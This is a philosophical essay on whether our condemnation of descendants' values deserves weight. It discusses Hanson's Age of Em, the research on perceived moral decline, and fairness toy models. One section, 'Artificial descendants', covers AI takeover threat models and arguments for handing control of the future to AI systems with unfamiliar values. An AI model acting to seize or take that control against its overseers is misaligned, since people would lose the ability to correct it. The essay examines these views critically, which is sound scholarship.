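# Would Our Ancestors Have Condemned Us? The Argument for Accepting Our Descendants' Values

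## The argument and where it comes from

The ancestor-condemnation argument concerns how far people should trust their disapproval of the values that later generations may hold. People who lived a few centuries ago would have condemned many opinions about sex, religion, rank and obedience that are ordinary today, and hardly anyone now takes that as a reason to give those opinions up. If our ancestors' disapproval of us counts for little, the argument goes, so does our disapproval of our descendants. Its chief source is Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, who set out the ideas it draws on in the introduction to his book *The Age of Em* (2016).

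Hanson begins there by telling his readers that they probably feel superior to their ancestors. They do not blame a farmer of long ago for believing what his elders taught him, but they would shudder at his ideas of sanitation and his attitudes to slavery, war, marriage, gender and religion. They would also shudder at the foragers who lived before farming. They think the difference exists because humanity has learned that the present ways are better. Hanson says that their descendants' habits and attitudes will probably differ from theirs by as much as theirs differ from their ancestors'. In his view, new attitudes come less from moral progress than from people adapting to new situations. (Moral progress here means change in values for the better, by some standard other than similarity to the judge's own values.) People from the old situation won't necessarily like the result, so a lot of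 what the descendants do will look wrong to present-day readers, and a lot more will look merely weird.

The rest of the book describes one such set of descendants, called ems (short for emulations), which are computer models of particular human brains that behave as the originals would. Because firms can copy the best workers without limit, wages fall until most ems can barely pay for the hardware that runs them, and they work for half or more of their waking hours. An em often makes a copy of itself that does a job for several hours and then ends. A present-day reader sees this as somebody dying, but on Hanson's account the em asks only whether it wants to remember the job. He expects most ems to love their work and to think it good to be an em. In *Book Review: Age of Em*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2016) praised Hanson's choice of example because it is likely to upset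 even people who say that changes in values don't bother them.

### The argument in four steps

Hanson's introduction contains the comparison but stops before any conclusion about how readers should treat their own disapproval. With the conclusion put in, the argument runs:

1. Earlier generations would have condemned many of our values.
2. Their condemnation gives us little reason to reject those values.
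3. We stand to our descendants as our ancestors stood to us, in every respect that matters to the argument (the symmetry claim).
4. So our condemnation of our descendants' values carries little weight.

Few people dispute the historical claim that earlier generations would have condemned much of modern life, but nearly everyone behaves as if that condemnation counts for little. A woman who learns that her great-great-grandfather would have called her marriage outside the church a disgrace does not reconsider the marriage.

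The argument needs the symmetry claim to get from our ancestors' view of us to how we should view our descendants. How much the claim has to establish depends on why the ancestors' condemnation counts for little. If the reason is that they had never seen the life they were condemning, the symmetry claim looks fairly safe, because nobody today has seen the em world either. If the reason is that they didn't know things people have since found out, such as facts about disease or about what women do when universities admit them, the claim holds only if our descendants will also have changed their values because they found something out. Hanson's own account of why values change gives little ground for expecting that.

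### Evidence, fairness and forecast

The argument comes in two versions, which need different support. In the evidential version, condemnation by an earlier generation is poor evidence that a change is bad, just as a smoke alarm that goes off whenever somebody makes toast is poor evidence of a fire. Alexander lists racial equality, more open sexuality and secularism among the changes that traditionalist ancestors would have disapproved of. If they would have condemned all of these changes, and none of them was bad, then our condemnation of an em who lets a copy end tells us little about whether the em is doing wrong.

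The fairness version of the argument holds that a generation that would have rejected its ancestors' veto may not impose one on its descendants. In *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, an interview with Hanson about the book, Andy Fitch summarizes Hanson as asking us not to disown our descendants if we don't believe our ancestors should have disowned us. Hanson neither adopts nor corrects this summary in his answer, which is about travellers who come home from foreign lands and cannot make anybody love those places.

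If a generation has excellent grounds for thinking that some coming change is bad, it may condemn the change under the evidential version of the argument, but under the fairness version it still may not interfere. The two versions also differ in whom they apply to. The evidential version applies even to a hermit with no power over anyone, because it concerns what he should believe. The fairness version doesn't apply to him, because it is a rule about vetoes and he has no power to veto anything.

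Neither version follows from the prediction alone that values will change, and Hanson's book is mostly prediction. He told Fitch that he was not trying to recommend the em world and that his job was only to say what is likely to happen. In answers that Econlib (2016) published, he said he was writing as an expert on facts, not values. He still rated some possible futures for the questioner on a scale from 0 for the worst case to 10 for the best. He gave a 2 to a future in which humans carry on without any AI until they die out naturally, and a 5 to one that reaches the em stage. He took off a tenth of a point if biological humans went extinct a year after that. He justifies the 5 by the better chance of continuing further and doesn't appeal to the opinions of ancestors.

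Somebody could accept every forecast in the book and still give the em era a 1. Alexander goes some way towards that position. In his reply, *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson noted that Alexander accepted nearly everything the book claims about what cheap ems would bring, but disagreed with him about how likely the scenario is and how valuable the resulting civilisation would be. Hanson claimed less expertise on the question of value, and granted that it is quite reasonable to worry about what we will lose.

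### How little "little weight" claims

The conclusion that our condemnation carries little weight is easily inflated, for example into the claim that future values will be good. Alexander says he is infuriated when people note that their ancestors would have disapproved of them, feel cleverer than their ancestors, and so approve in advance of any change the future may bring. In response, he recalls a science-fiction story set in an ordinary spacefaring future, with mighty starships and no scarcity, in which rape was legal and the characters regarded opposition to it as bigotry. Readers were furious with the author for even imagining it. Alexander thinks people can cheerfully accept all possible future values only because the ones they picture are always slightly more progressive than their own.

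The story seems to me a hard objection to answer for anyone who approves of our descendants' values in advance, but the four-step argument doesn't require that approval. It concludes only that our condemnation carries little weight, just as a person who ignores a faulty smoke alarm has concluded only that the noise doesn't settle whether there is a fire. The story still makes some trouble for this weaker conclusion, because few readers will agree that it applies to their condemnation of the society in the story. Anyone who wants to keep the argument has to explain why that case is different or accept the conclusion there too.

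The other exaggerated form of the argument is that we should do nothing about our descendants' values. Hanson claims much less. In a blog post, *On Disowning Descendants*, he starts with parents who think of disowning a child for refusing to fight in a war or for working for a cigarette manufacturer. He says they should first ask whether patriotism or opposition to smoking is really one of their core values, or a revisable opinion they adopted in support of something deeper. He says they should also first study the child's life and views in some detail.

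Hanson then extends the argument to whole eras. Foragers who lived beside farmers often strongly criticised farmer culture, as farmers often did industrial culture, and many must have felt tempted to disown any descendants who adopted the new ways. Hanson says we would have advised them to look closely first, and he gives the same advice to readers who want to prevent the em future. He asks them to see what its typical residents enjoy and take pride in, and to listen to those residents' criticisms of the readers' own era. If readers do all that and still want to disown their descendants, he writes, "I cannot confidently say you are wrong."

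This advice is much weaker than the conclusion of the four-step argument. It discounts condemnation by people who haven't looked, but has little bearing on condemnation by people who have. The book's closing passage repeats the advice and grants that readers who reject the em future may be staying true to their core values. So Hanson's comparison invites the full argument, and others find it in his work, but he does not clearly endorse it in these texts.

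### What changes when values change

Hanson's introduction discusses habits and attitudes together, but the argument depends on separating them. Values are what people care about for its own sake and what they judge right or wrong. If a grandfather thinks grown children owe their parents obedience and his granddaughter thinks they don't, the two differ in values. If he laid his babies on their stomachs because he believed it was safer, and she lays hers on their backs because she has read otherwise, they differ in a factual belief but care about the same thing. If he darned his socks and she throws hers away, the most likely explanation is the price of socks, which is a difference in circumstances.

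A fair part of what makes modern readers shudder at the past comes from differences in beliefs and circumstances rather than values. Hanson's list includes sanitation, for example, but a household with no piped water and no knowledge of germs may have cared about cleanliness as much as anybody. Hanson partly concedes this when he remarks that ancestors without modern wealth could not have copied some modern habits. The visible differences between then and now therefore overstate how far values have changed. A forecast that descendants will differ from us "by as much" repeats the overstatement if it is read as a forecast about values alone.

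Values can change through selection, drift or reasons. In selection, values spread because their holders survive, multiply, win or are copied more than others. If devout families in a valley raise six children each and the rest raise one, the valley grows more devout even though nobody has changed their mind. Drift is change that neither selection nor better reasons steer in a consistent direction. For example, a circle of friends might go from prizing frankness to prizing tact over twenty years, and then back, without knowing why. Values change through reasons when, for example, a father who lets only his sons stay out late drops the rule because a daughter asks him what the difference is and he can't find one.

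When Hanson writes of people adapting to new situations, the phrase takes in selection, and it takes in people who bend their own attitudes to fit a new life. It leaves little room for the father. (In later writing Hanson puts much more of recent change down to drift.)

What condemnation could be evidence of depends on one's view of morality. Moral realism holds that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone values, so a whole generation can get them wrong. Anti-realism denies that there are such truths. An anti-realist who wants to use the evidential version of the argument therefore has to say what else the ancestors were wrong about, such as what they would have thought after learning more and reflecting.

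### Artificial descendants

The argument matters now because Hanson and others use it against the view that AI systems with unfamiliar values would be a disaster. In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As Hanson paraphrases them, they argue that an AI's makers can infer little from its training about what it will want once it is far more powerful, that most of the things it could want would lead it to kill everyone, and that a future it controlled would have little value. Hanson (2025) replied the day the book came out, in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*. He argued that this reasoning proves far too much because it applies to any descendants changed by selection or training, including human ones, so anyone who accepts it should also fear their own great-grandchildren.

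The retort persuades only readers who are already sure that changed human descendants would not be a disaster, and the ancestor comparison has to provide that confidence. Readers who lack it can agree that the two cases are alike and still fear both.

The comparison applies to AI systems only if they also count as descendants. Hanson (2012) treated them as such in his comment on *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, a paper by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon. He quoted their warning that machines that outclass humans in every useful capacity may destroy what humans value, replaced the machines with the word "descendants", and observed that the worry reads just as well. He argued that it hardly matters whether the descendants are metal or meat, because the worry is that they could have more power and different values. He called people who want thorough central control over such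 change "value totalitarians", but admitted that their approach was worth considering among other responses.

Hanson defended the step more fully in a Quillette essay, *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023). He uses "genes" to mean whatever parts of a person code for the behaviour of that person and their descendants. He says that most human genes in this sense have been in culture rather than DNA for at least ten thousand years. He concludes that AIs are "literally our descendants" because people are now giving them tendencies to express and value laughter, friendship, music, law and liberty, and the AIs will tend to pass these on to the systems they help to build.

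The definition may be too broad. The person who reposted the 2012 comment online pointed out that we can call a nuclear weapon or a computer virus our child without learning anything about how to treat it. Anyone who extends the argument to AI has to show that AI systems resemble descendants in the respects that matter, which is the symmetry claim again, applied to a harder case.

Matthew Barnett makes a similar comparison in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a series of notes on the Effective Altruism Forum. He is happy to grant AI systems some control of the future, as he would grant it to human children who do not share his exact values. He finds the preference for human values over AI values largely arbitrary from an impartial standpoint. His argument is close to the fairness version of the argument, although he also relies on the expectation that AIs will think much as people do.

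In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), the blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues for giving most high-stakes decisions to AIs that revise their values by reflection. One reply to the worry that the outcome would be alien to us is that human values will shift dramatically over long periods anyway, so that strangeness is "not a unique downside". This reply borrows only the prediction that values will change and doesn't depend on any claim about our ancestors. Bentham's Bulldog also hopes that values will change in response to reasons, whereas Hanson expects them to change through adaptation.

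In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Frank Lantz describes a series of conversations in which Hanson tries to recast fear of AI as one case of a wider fear of the future and of changing values. Hanson wrote in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* that, with or without AI, the future was never going to be "aligned" with present wishes.

Critics make five replies. The first is that our ancestors' condemnation of us failed for reasons that don't apply to our condemnation of our descendants. The second is that fairness doesn't entitle people who don't yet exist to whatever values they might turn out to have. The third is that past changes in values were mostly improvements, while selection would drive the coming ones. The fourth is that the coming changes will be too fast or go too far for the past to be a guide. The fifth is that people may stand by their own values even if those values are, in Alexander's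 words, "provincial and arbitrary".

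## What earlier generations' condemnation shows about ours

Plenty of evidence suggests that earlier generations would have condemned many of our values. About two thousand years ago, the Roman historian Livy lamented his fellow citizens' morals. Alexander, in *Is There An Illusion Of Moral Decline?*, lists what Livy probably had in mind: the ancestral rites, chastity before marriage, commoners' deference to patricians, and an old law that let a husband kill his wife if he caught her drinking. Alexander thinks Livy would find modern America morally insane. In 1624 Thomas Barnes, a London minister, complained that the young had never been so saucy and that people no longer dreaded the magistrate.

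Alexander also imagines a more recent case, an American born in 1940 whose parents taught that morality meant going to church, staying chaste until marriage, working hard and keeping off drugs. By his figures, church membership fell from 75% to 50% between 1940 and 2020, premarital sex rose from 20% to 75%, and marijuana use rose from 4% to 49%. Someone who still held the values of 1940 would condemn the America of 2020 even if they remembered the past accurately.

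The claim still needs qualifying. In *Axiological Futurism*, a paper on how to study the future of values, Danaher thinks it quite likely that we hold moral beliefs our ancestors would find abhorrent. But he allows that some people may always have contested even the view that slaves and women ranked below property-owning men, so "our ancestors" means most of them. Livy never saw America, so his verdict on it is a reconstruction from his values, and nobody knows whether he would have softened after a year there.

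### Warnings that came true

People usually list old condemnations as embarrassments. Plato has Socrates warn that writing will make learners forgetful because they will rely on written marks instead of their memories. Protzko and Schooler remark in *What I Didn't Grow Up With Is Dangerous* that it would be hard to find anyone today who complains about the corrupting influence of books.

Some people who condemned a change correctly predicted its effects. Socrates warned that writing would weaken memory, and few educated people now know a long poem by heart. Critics of easier divorce expected more divorces, and they were right. Textile workers feared that machines would put them out of work, and the machines did. A preacher who warned his congregation in 1940 that many of their grandchildren would leave the church would also have been right. Later generations rejected the judgment that these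 changes were bad, either because they thought the gains outweighed the loss or because they no longer saw a loss.

One objection is that anyone can pick cases that fit the argument. People also warned that same-sex marriage would lead to legal bestiality and that Dungeons & Dragons would lead its players to Satanism, and neither happened. Preachers have predicted the Rapture for many dates that passed without it. Neither a list of accurate forecasts nor a list of failed ones shows how reliable such warnings are. To measure that, somebody would have to collect warnings without knowing how they turned out and then check them. Checking them would be difficult too. Engineers repaired a great deal of software before the year 2000, and people still disagree about whether the warnings of computer failure were wrong or led to the repairs that prevented it.

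The reply is fair, but the true warnings still matter because they affect what sort of mistake the ancestors made. A man who opposed admitting women to universities because he thought study would ruin their health was wrong about a fact, and he would have had to withdraw his objection once he met healthy graduates. Socrates warned that writing would weaken memory, and if he met a modern reader who can't recite ten lines, he could say he was right. The more the old condemnations resemble Socrates' warning, the fewer of them were mistakes by the standards of the people who made them.

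### Whether people see decline whatever happens

More generally, people may see moral decline regardless of what is going on around them, in which case their condemnation is no evidence about the changes they condemn. Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023) tested this in *The illusion of moral decline*, starting with 177 questions that pollsters had put to 220,772 Americans between 1949 and 2019 about whether other people's morals had changed. On 84% of the questions, most respondents said that morals had declined, and they said so as often in the early surveys as in the late ones. For 58 similar questions in 59 other countries, the figure was 86%.

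In their own surveys, Mastroianni and Gilbert asked Americans to rate how "kind, honest, nice, and good" people were at various dates, on a seven-point scale. One sample of 387 respondents gave people in 2021 an average rating of 4.27, compared with 4.96 for people in the year the respondent turned twenty and 5.13 for people in the year the respondent was born. The averages for twenty and forty years before the respondent's birth were 5.14 and 5.05. Respondents thus believed that the decline began around the time they were born.

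To find out whether there had been a decline, the two psychologists used 107 survey questions about people's current conduct and character, such as whether the respondent had let a stranger go ahead in a queue during the past year. Pollsters had put these questions to about 4.5 million people between 1965 and 2020, asking each question at least twice, at least ten years apart. On average, the year of the survey accounted for less than 0.3% of the variation in the answers. Cooperation in laboratory games has not declined either. In the Harvard Gazette's *Moral breakdown is a fake problem* (2023), Mastroianni describes an analysis of 511 experiments on cooperation, run between 1961 and 2017. The researchers expected to find that cooperation had fallen, but it had risen by 10%.

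Mastroianni and Gilbert suggest that two mental habits produce the illusion. People notice bad news about strangers more than good news, which makes the present look bad, and their bad memories fade faster than their good ones, which makes the past look better. This explanation fits the finding that respondents saw no decline in the years before they were born, which they can't remember. It also fits the finding that people said the individuals they knew personally had improved over fifteen years.

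If Mastroianni and Gilbert are right, people readily report a decline when none is taking place, which makes their reports poor evidence of one. But the findings can't show how readily people would report a real decline, because on this account there was none in the period studied. There are also signs that people can tell one change from another. In the same polls, 59% of respondents said that the treatment of African Americans had improved, and about half said the same about the treatment of people with physical disabilities and of gay people.

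The research also leaves out much of what the ancestor-condemnation argument is about, namely changes in what people count as right and wrong. Mastroianni and Gilbert excluded from their first set of questions conduct whose moral relevance had changed a lot over time, such as men holding doors for women, and conduct Americans disagree about, such as churchgoing. That makes sense if the aim is to learn whether people think others have become less kind.

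Alexander has a similar complaint about the 107 questions, none of which, by his count, dealt with sex, marriage, divorce, child-rearing, drugs, religion or hard work. Most cover only the years from about 2000 to 2015, and he doubts that the answers reflect how people behave. In the one series he found that goes back to the 1960s, the share of respondents who said they would be afraid to walk alone at night near their homes rose only from 34% to 37%, while the violent crime rate rose to about two and a half times its earlier level. In another series, the share of Americans who find other people trustworthy fell from about 45% to about 30% in fifty years, which Mastroianni and Gilbert's method classes as a negligible change.

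Alexander suspected that their way of measuring change made a large fall look small, and the arithmetic supports him. If trust falls steadily from 45% to 30%, a drop of one third, and pollsters question the same number of people every year, the year accounts for only about 0.8% of the variation in the answers. Nearly all the variation is between trusting and distrusting people within the same year.

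His own explanation is that each generation judges the present by standards it absorbed in childhood, and sees a decline because people have stopped trying to meet those standards. This would explain why respondents date the decline from their own birth. He thinks it also explains why they gave a slightly lower rating to people forty years before their birth, but that difference is small enough to be chance. On this view the perception of decline is an accurate measure of how far society has moved from the judge's own values. But that gives little support to anyone who wants to give condemnation weight, because society can move away from a person's values by improving as well as by getting worse.

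In *Kids these days*, the psychologists Protzko and Schooler (2019) studied how such judgements depend on who makes them. They asked 3,458 American adults whether children had changed since their own childhood. On average, respondents thought children had become less respectful and less fond of reading, but no less intelligent. The most authoritarian respondents saw the greatest decline in respect, and the best-read saw the greatest decline in interest in books. Those who scored highest on a vocabulary test were the most likely to think children were becoming less intelligent, although intelligence scores in the United States have been rising.

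In a further experiment, Protzko and Schooler gave 1,500 people a test of how well-read they were, then told them at random that they had scored in the top or bottom 15%. Those told they were in the bottom 15% remembered enjoying reading less as children, and this altered memory led them to take a very slightly kinder view of children today. Their follow-up, *Who Denigrates Today's Youth?* (2022), found that older adults judged the young more harshly on all ten traits, although the difference for intelligence could be due to chance. Respondents who were less entitled themselves saw more entitlement in the young, but there was no such link for self-sufficiency.

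Protzko and Schooler concede that they can't rule out real declines, but they think one in reading or respect is unlikely, because people have made the same complaints for 2,500 years and children can hardly have been getting steadily worse all that time. This reasoning works only if every generation complains by the same standard. A grandmother, her daughter and her granddaughter could each be right if the first complains that children no longer know the psalms by heart, the second that they no longer read novels, and the third that they no longer finish magazine articles.

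### Condemnation as a test with error rates

How much weight a generation's condemnation deserves depends on how often it condemns changes for the worse and how often it condemns changes for the better. Nobody knows these rates, but made-up ones show how the inference works. Suppose a generation condemns 90% of changes for the worse and 80% of changes for the better, and that 300 of the next 1,000 changes are for the worse. It condemns 270 of those 300, along with 560 of the 700 changes for the better. So 270 of the 830 changes it condemns are for the worse, which means its condemnation raises the chance that a change is for the worse from 30% to only about 33%.

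If 800 of the 1,000 changes are for the worse, the same generation condemns 720 of them and 160 of the 200 good ones. About 82% of the 880 condemned changes are then bad, compared with 80% of all the changes. In general, condemnation multiplies the odds that a change is bad by the ratio of the rate at which bad changes are condemned to the rate at which good ones are, here 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125. Because this ratio is so close to one, condemnation barely changes any starting estimate.

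| Chance that a change is bad, before any verdict | If the generation condemns it | If the generation does not condemn it |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 33% | 18% |
| 80% | 82% | 67% |

At these rates the evidential version of the argument succeeds, since our condemnation of a change would give us hardly any new reason to think it bad. But we still need a starting estimate of how likely the change is to be bad, and the difference between 30% and 80% is far larger than anything condemnation adds. That estimate has to come from elsewhere, chiefly from what drives the change. It may be low if people mostly revise their values because they find better reasons, but there may be grounds for a much higher estimate if selection drives most of the change.

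At these rates, a generation condemns nearly every change, so its failure to condemn one is better evidence than its condemnation. This is why the figures in the last column of the table shift much further than those in the middle one. Similarly, a reader of *The Age of Em* learns more about a custom if he doesn't mind it than if it makes him shudder.

The conclusion depends on false alarms being nearly as common as correct ones. If the generation condemned only 30% of changes for the better, its condemnation would raise the chance that a change was bad from 30% to 56%, so it would deserve more than a little weight. Lists of improvements that our ancestors would have condemned, such as racial equality, therefore show that false alarms happened, but not how often. To find the rate, one would also have to count the improvements that our ancestors welcomed or ignored, and the changes for the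 worse that they were right to condemn. Some of those bad changes left no trace because the condemnation prevented them. For example, if the elders of a village once talked its young men out of duelling, the duels don't appear in any history of changing values.

The rates may also differ between kinds of condemnation. Hanson's advice to study the descendants' lives before disowning them implies that people who have studied those lives raise fewer false alarms than people who haven't. The research on perceived decline can't test this, because pollsters ask for quick opinions about society at large.

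### Who decides that the ancestors were wrong

All of this assumes that somebody can sort changes into better and worse, and for past changes we do the sorting ourselves. We count Livy as mistaken about wives who drink because we think it monstrous to kill them. By his own standards, he was right and we are degenerate. Anyone who makes the ancestor-condemnation argument therefore trusts our moral judgement of Livy but distrusts the same judgement when we apply it to the ems.

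If our judgement is good enough to find Livy wrong, it isn't obvious why it should be too poor to find an em wrong for letting a copy end. If it is too poor for both, we can't justifiably say that Livy was wrong. We then have no record of ancestral error, which was our reason for distrusting our own judgement.

Relativism doesn't help the argument. A commenter on a LessWrong post that restates a philosophical paper, *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, objects that people a century from now may find moral catastrophes in 2025, but that no frame of reference is the one true one. If that is correct, nobody can count the moral errors of any generation, the 80% and 90% in the example have no meaning, and Livy's condemnations and ours are not evidence about each other.

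The dilemma does not restore anyone's confidence in his own condemnation, though. A person who is sure that Livy was wrong has to admit that intelligent, sincere people can make serious moral mistakes, and he should be able to say what protects him from doing the same. If he can't, his certainty about Livy is in tension with his confidence in his own condemnation, no matter who points this out.

One way to avoid relying on our own values is to count only the condemnations that our ancestors would have withdrawn if they had known more. One example is the man who feared for the health of women students, whom both realists and anti-realists can call mistaken. But this list would be much shorter than the usual one, because it would leave out every warning that came true and that its author would still stand by. It would also give us reason to doubt our own condemnation only where that condemnation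 rests on a forecast that could turn out false. Someone who condemns the em world because he expects the ems to be miserable could be mistaken in the same way as the man who worried about the students, but this doesn't apply to someone who accepts Hanson's whole description and still condemns that world.

### What hindsight adds

A defender of the argument can reply that judging the past differs from judging the future, because we know how the past turned out. People who condemned votes for women had to guess at consequences that we can now observe. If judgement improves with information, we can consistently trust our judgement of the past and distrust our judgement of the future. The same reasoning gives us grounds to trust our descendants' judgement of their own lives over ours, since an em will know what it is like to be an em and no reader of Hanson's book does.

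This is a good reply to condemnations that rested on forecasts, but a much weaker one to the rest. Socrates and a modern schoolteacher could agree on everything that writing did to memory and still disagree about whether it was worth it, and another thousand years of observation wouldn't settle the disagreement. Later generations also lose information. Hardly anybody alive knows an epic by heart, so few people can draw on experience to compare that life with one among books.

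A change in values also shapes the people who later judge it, so a generation brought up with certain values will usually approve of them. We can use the same test as before to see how much weight its approval deserves. If a generation approves of 95% of the values it has acquired through changes for the better and 90% of those it has acquired through changes for the worse, its approval lowers a 30% chance that a change was bad to 29%, and an 80% chance to 79%. These numbers are also invented, but anyone who thinks the two rates are far apart needs examples of generations that inherited bad values and widely disapproved of them.

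So our descendants' approval of their own values would be about as poor a guide to whether those values are good as our condemnation of them. Our approval of our own values is no better a guide, which is a problem for anyone who treats the present as proof that our ancestors' worries were unfounded.

Better evidence would come from people who could have judged the change either way. A woman who leaves a strict religious community at forty has lived under both sets of values. Some people in her position come to regret leaving, so the testimony of those who don't is worth something. The first ems might provide similar evidence, since they would remember human lives. But if firms copy the ems who take best to the work, eventually most of the ems left to ask will be ones who liked it.

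### Blind spots and false alarms

The philosopher Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, draws a different lesson from much the same history. He argues that our society is probably guilty of a moral catastrophe without knowing it. He defines a moral catastrophe as serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which many people share responsibility. His first reason is inductive. Nearly every other society has oppressed people over some irrelevant difference, fought needless wars or routinely tortured prisoners, and many of those responsible believed they were doing right. He thinks it would be naive to suppose that our generation alone has got everything right.

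Williams explicitly assumes moral realism and relies on present judgement to condemn the crusaders and the slave-owners. His Roman example shows how he can do this without facing the same dilemma as the ancestor-condemnation argument. The Romans congratulated themselves on being civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice, and they were right that this was progress, but they were also crucifying people and owning slaves. A generation can judge its predecessors correctly on one point and still be wrong on others, so we can consistently trust our verdict on the Romans and expect our moral views in general to be incomplete.

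But the Romans failed to condemn something terrible that they were used to, whereas the ancestor-condemnation argument depends on people having condemned something good because it was strange to them. Most of Williams's cases resemble the Roman one, and they show how easily people wrongly approve of their own way of life. This gives us at least as much reason to doubt our descendants' approval of themselves as to doubt our disapproval of them. If hundreds of generations have wrongly believed that they had the right values, the next few hundred may do the same.

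Williams's second reason, which doesn't depend on history, is that a society could be catastrophically wrong in many ways, and being fairly sure it has avoided each one doesn't justify being sure it has avoided them all. Someone who is 95% confident of each of 15 independent claims, for example that the treatment of prisoners or the world's poor is not a catastrophe, should be only about 46% confident that all 15 are true (0.95^15 ≈ 0.46). Williams thinks a full list would be much longer and that some items would deserve more doubt.

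Some of the possible errors on Williams's list rest on opposite assumptions. If human fetuses have the same right to life as adults, the United States has tolerated about a million killings a year. If neither fetuses nor animals matter morally, a culture that leads women to carry accidental pregnancies to term imposes needless burdens on them. Williams also includes divorce, since more than 800,000 American couples a year break a solemn promise to stay together, which would be a disaster if keeping promises matters as much as avoiding harm. In that case, the people who condemned easier divorce were right by a standard that a philosopher today takes seriously enough to list.

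Because the errors point in different directions, knowing that we are probably wrong about something doesn't help us judge whether a given future change would correct a mistake or add one. Williams recommends treating intellectual progress as an urgent moral priority, and saving resources and staying flexible so that society can change course quickly once it finds its mistake. He doesn't conclude that we should accept whatever values come next, and his advice makes sense only if people can tell a discovered mistake from a mere change of taste.

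### What follows from expecting change

The mere expectation that values will change supports very different responses. Hopster and Danaher (2022), in *The normative significance of future moral revolutions*, identify eight in the philosophical literature and endorse none. They analyse how the responses depend on ethical and metaethical assumptions, and whether each concerns what to believe or what to do. In a blog post introducing the paper, *The Normative Significance of Future Moral Revolutions (New Paper)* (2022), Danaher says a key insight is that the right response depends on how certain people are about the future.

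The implications of the ancestor-condemnation argument depend on how much we know about future values. Someone who knows only that a great change in values is coming can't tell which of his present beliefs it will overturn, so he has no reason to give up any particular one. At most he has a reason for general modesty, much as Williams recommends. If he knows which way opinion will move, he has more choices. In *Axiological Futurism*, Danaher describes people who want to find out where moral progress lies and get there early. He adds that people convinced that present values are correct should also study how those values might change, so that they can guard against the change.

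Danaher cites American judges who have based decisions partly on a wish to be on the "right side of history". A judge who does this treats a forecast of what people will think as evidence of what is right. That reasoning works only if values tend to improve, and the error rates don't justify assuming that they do.

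## Whether fairness forbids us to block our descendants' values

In 2023 Hanson wrote that if people had really understood the changes ahead of them, most would probably have voted against most of those changes. His example was nuclear energy, which the public in effect voted against half a century earlier, when it thought it could picture a nuclear future unusually clearly. He added that if long-term change has been good on balance, that is partly because people didn't know what was coming. He fears that people who can picture a future full of AI will stop that change, and then the next big one, until progress ends.

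Many readers will feel that their ancestors had no right to veto their values, whether or not their ancestors' condemnation was good evidence against those values. The fairness version of the argument turns that feeling into a rule that no generation may impose on its descendants the kind of veto it would have refused to accept from its ancestors.

A rule of fairness has to hold for every generation. A rule that lets each generation block whatever it condemns in the next one's values does badly on that test, because only one generation can make full use of the permission they all share. The first generation with enough power to make its veto last settles what everyone after it will care about, and later generations are left with a right to block changes that no longer happen. If the farmers of three thousand years ago had had that power, there might still be people today, but they would have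 farmers' values, and none of them would be us.

### Three generations under three rules

Suppose that on a small island the first generation keeps Sunday for worship and thinks it wrong to do anything else that day. If nobody interferes, the second generation will keep Sunday as a day of rest without worship, and the third will treat it like any other day. Each generation cares how people live both in its own time and afterwards. It gives 10 points to a period in which people live by its own ideal, 4 to a period one step away and none to a period two steps away. The table adds up these invented points over all three periods. "The third's values" are those the third generation would hold without interference.

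| Rule | What happens to Sunday | By the first's values | By the second's values | By the third's values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each may veto | worship, worship, worship | 30 | 12 | 0 |
| None may interfere | worship, rest, ordinary day | 14 | 18 | 14 |
| Each may persuade, and the second persuades the third | worship, rest, rest | 18 | 24 | 8 |

Compared with leaving everyone alone, the veto scores 16 points higher by the first generation's values, but 6 lower by the second's and 14 lower by the third's. Successful persuasion scores 6 points higher by the second generation's values and 6 lower by the values the third generation held before being persuaded. The third generation now agrees that people need a common day off, and would give the outcome 24 points.

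If the second generation had been the first with the power to veto, it could have forced the same outcome on its children, with the same points. Persuasion is different because the children can hear the argument, reject it and open their shops on Sunday.

Asking each generation how it likes its own period would not help either, since people usually approve of the values they were brought up with. If a veto succeeds, the grandchildren will think it right to keep Sunday for worship, so nobody will complain.

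### What our ancestors had reason to do

The first islanders get 30 points if they use a veto and 14 if they give it up, so by their own values they have every reason to use it. Their grandchildren can be glad that the first islanders failed without thinking them irrational, or even wrong to try. Similarly, a chess player who is relieved that her opponent missed a winning move doesn't think he was wrong to look for one. The fairness version relies on our being in the same position as our ancestors, but if we are, we have the same sort of reason to resist our descendants' values as our ancestors had to resist ours, which is a serious problem for the argument.

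Nesov (2010), in *Value Deathism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, took this side against Hanson and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Goertzel had said that human values have always changed and will go on changing, and Hanson had said it was "ok (if not ideal) if our descendants' values deviate from ours". The title plays on "deathism", the habit of deciding that death is acceptable because nobody can avoid it. Nesov thinks people make the same mistake about values. They see that change is very hard to stop and conclude that it does no harm, although a loss nobody can prevent is still a loss. He doesn't think slow change is any better than sudden change. It is easier to regard as normal, but the future still falls just as far short of what it could have been, judged by our values.

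Some who replied to Nesov wanted later generations to decide because they will know more. One expected his own values to change if he lived to see the future, and wanted them to. Another pointed out that his ancestors disapproved of lending at interest, and thought they would have changed their minds if they had seen how well loans work in a modern economy. Like the example of the man who feared for women students' health, this supports deferring only to people who have learned something. A third commenter suspected that the two sides meant different things by values. Goertzel and Hanson seemed to have in mind differences like those between modern Westerners and ancient Greeks, while people who fear AI are thinking of values all civilisations have shared, such as not stabbing someone who has just saved your life. A person could accept losing the first kind of values and still fight to keep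 the second.

In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, the philosopher Carlsmith argues that Hanson's forecast, if true, strengthens the case for interfering. If human values would drift, even without AI, until our descendants made a world that was worthless by our values, then anyone who cares whether the future is good has a reason to exert more control over it.

Hanson counters by asking whether we aren't glad that the ancient Greeks didn't replace us with people more like themselves. Carlsmith thinks this is a bad test, for much the same reason that the islanders' contentment is a bad test. If we set up a future full of beings who want as much suffering as possible, they too will be glad that we didn't interfere.

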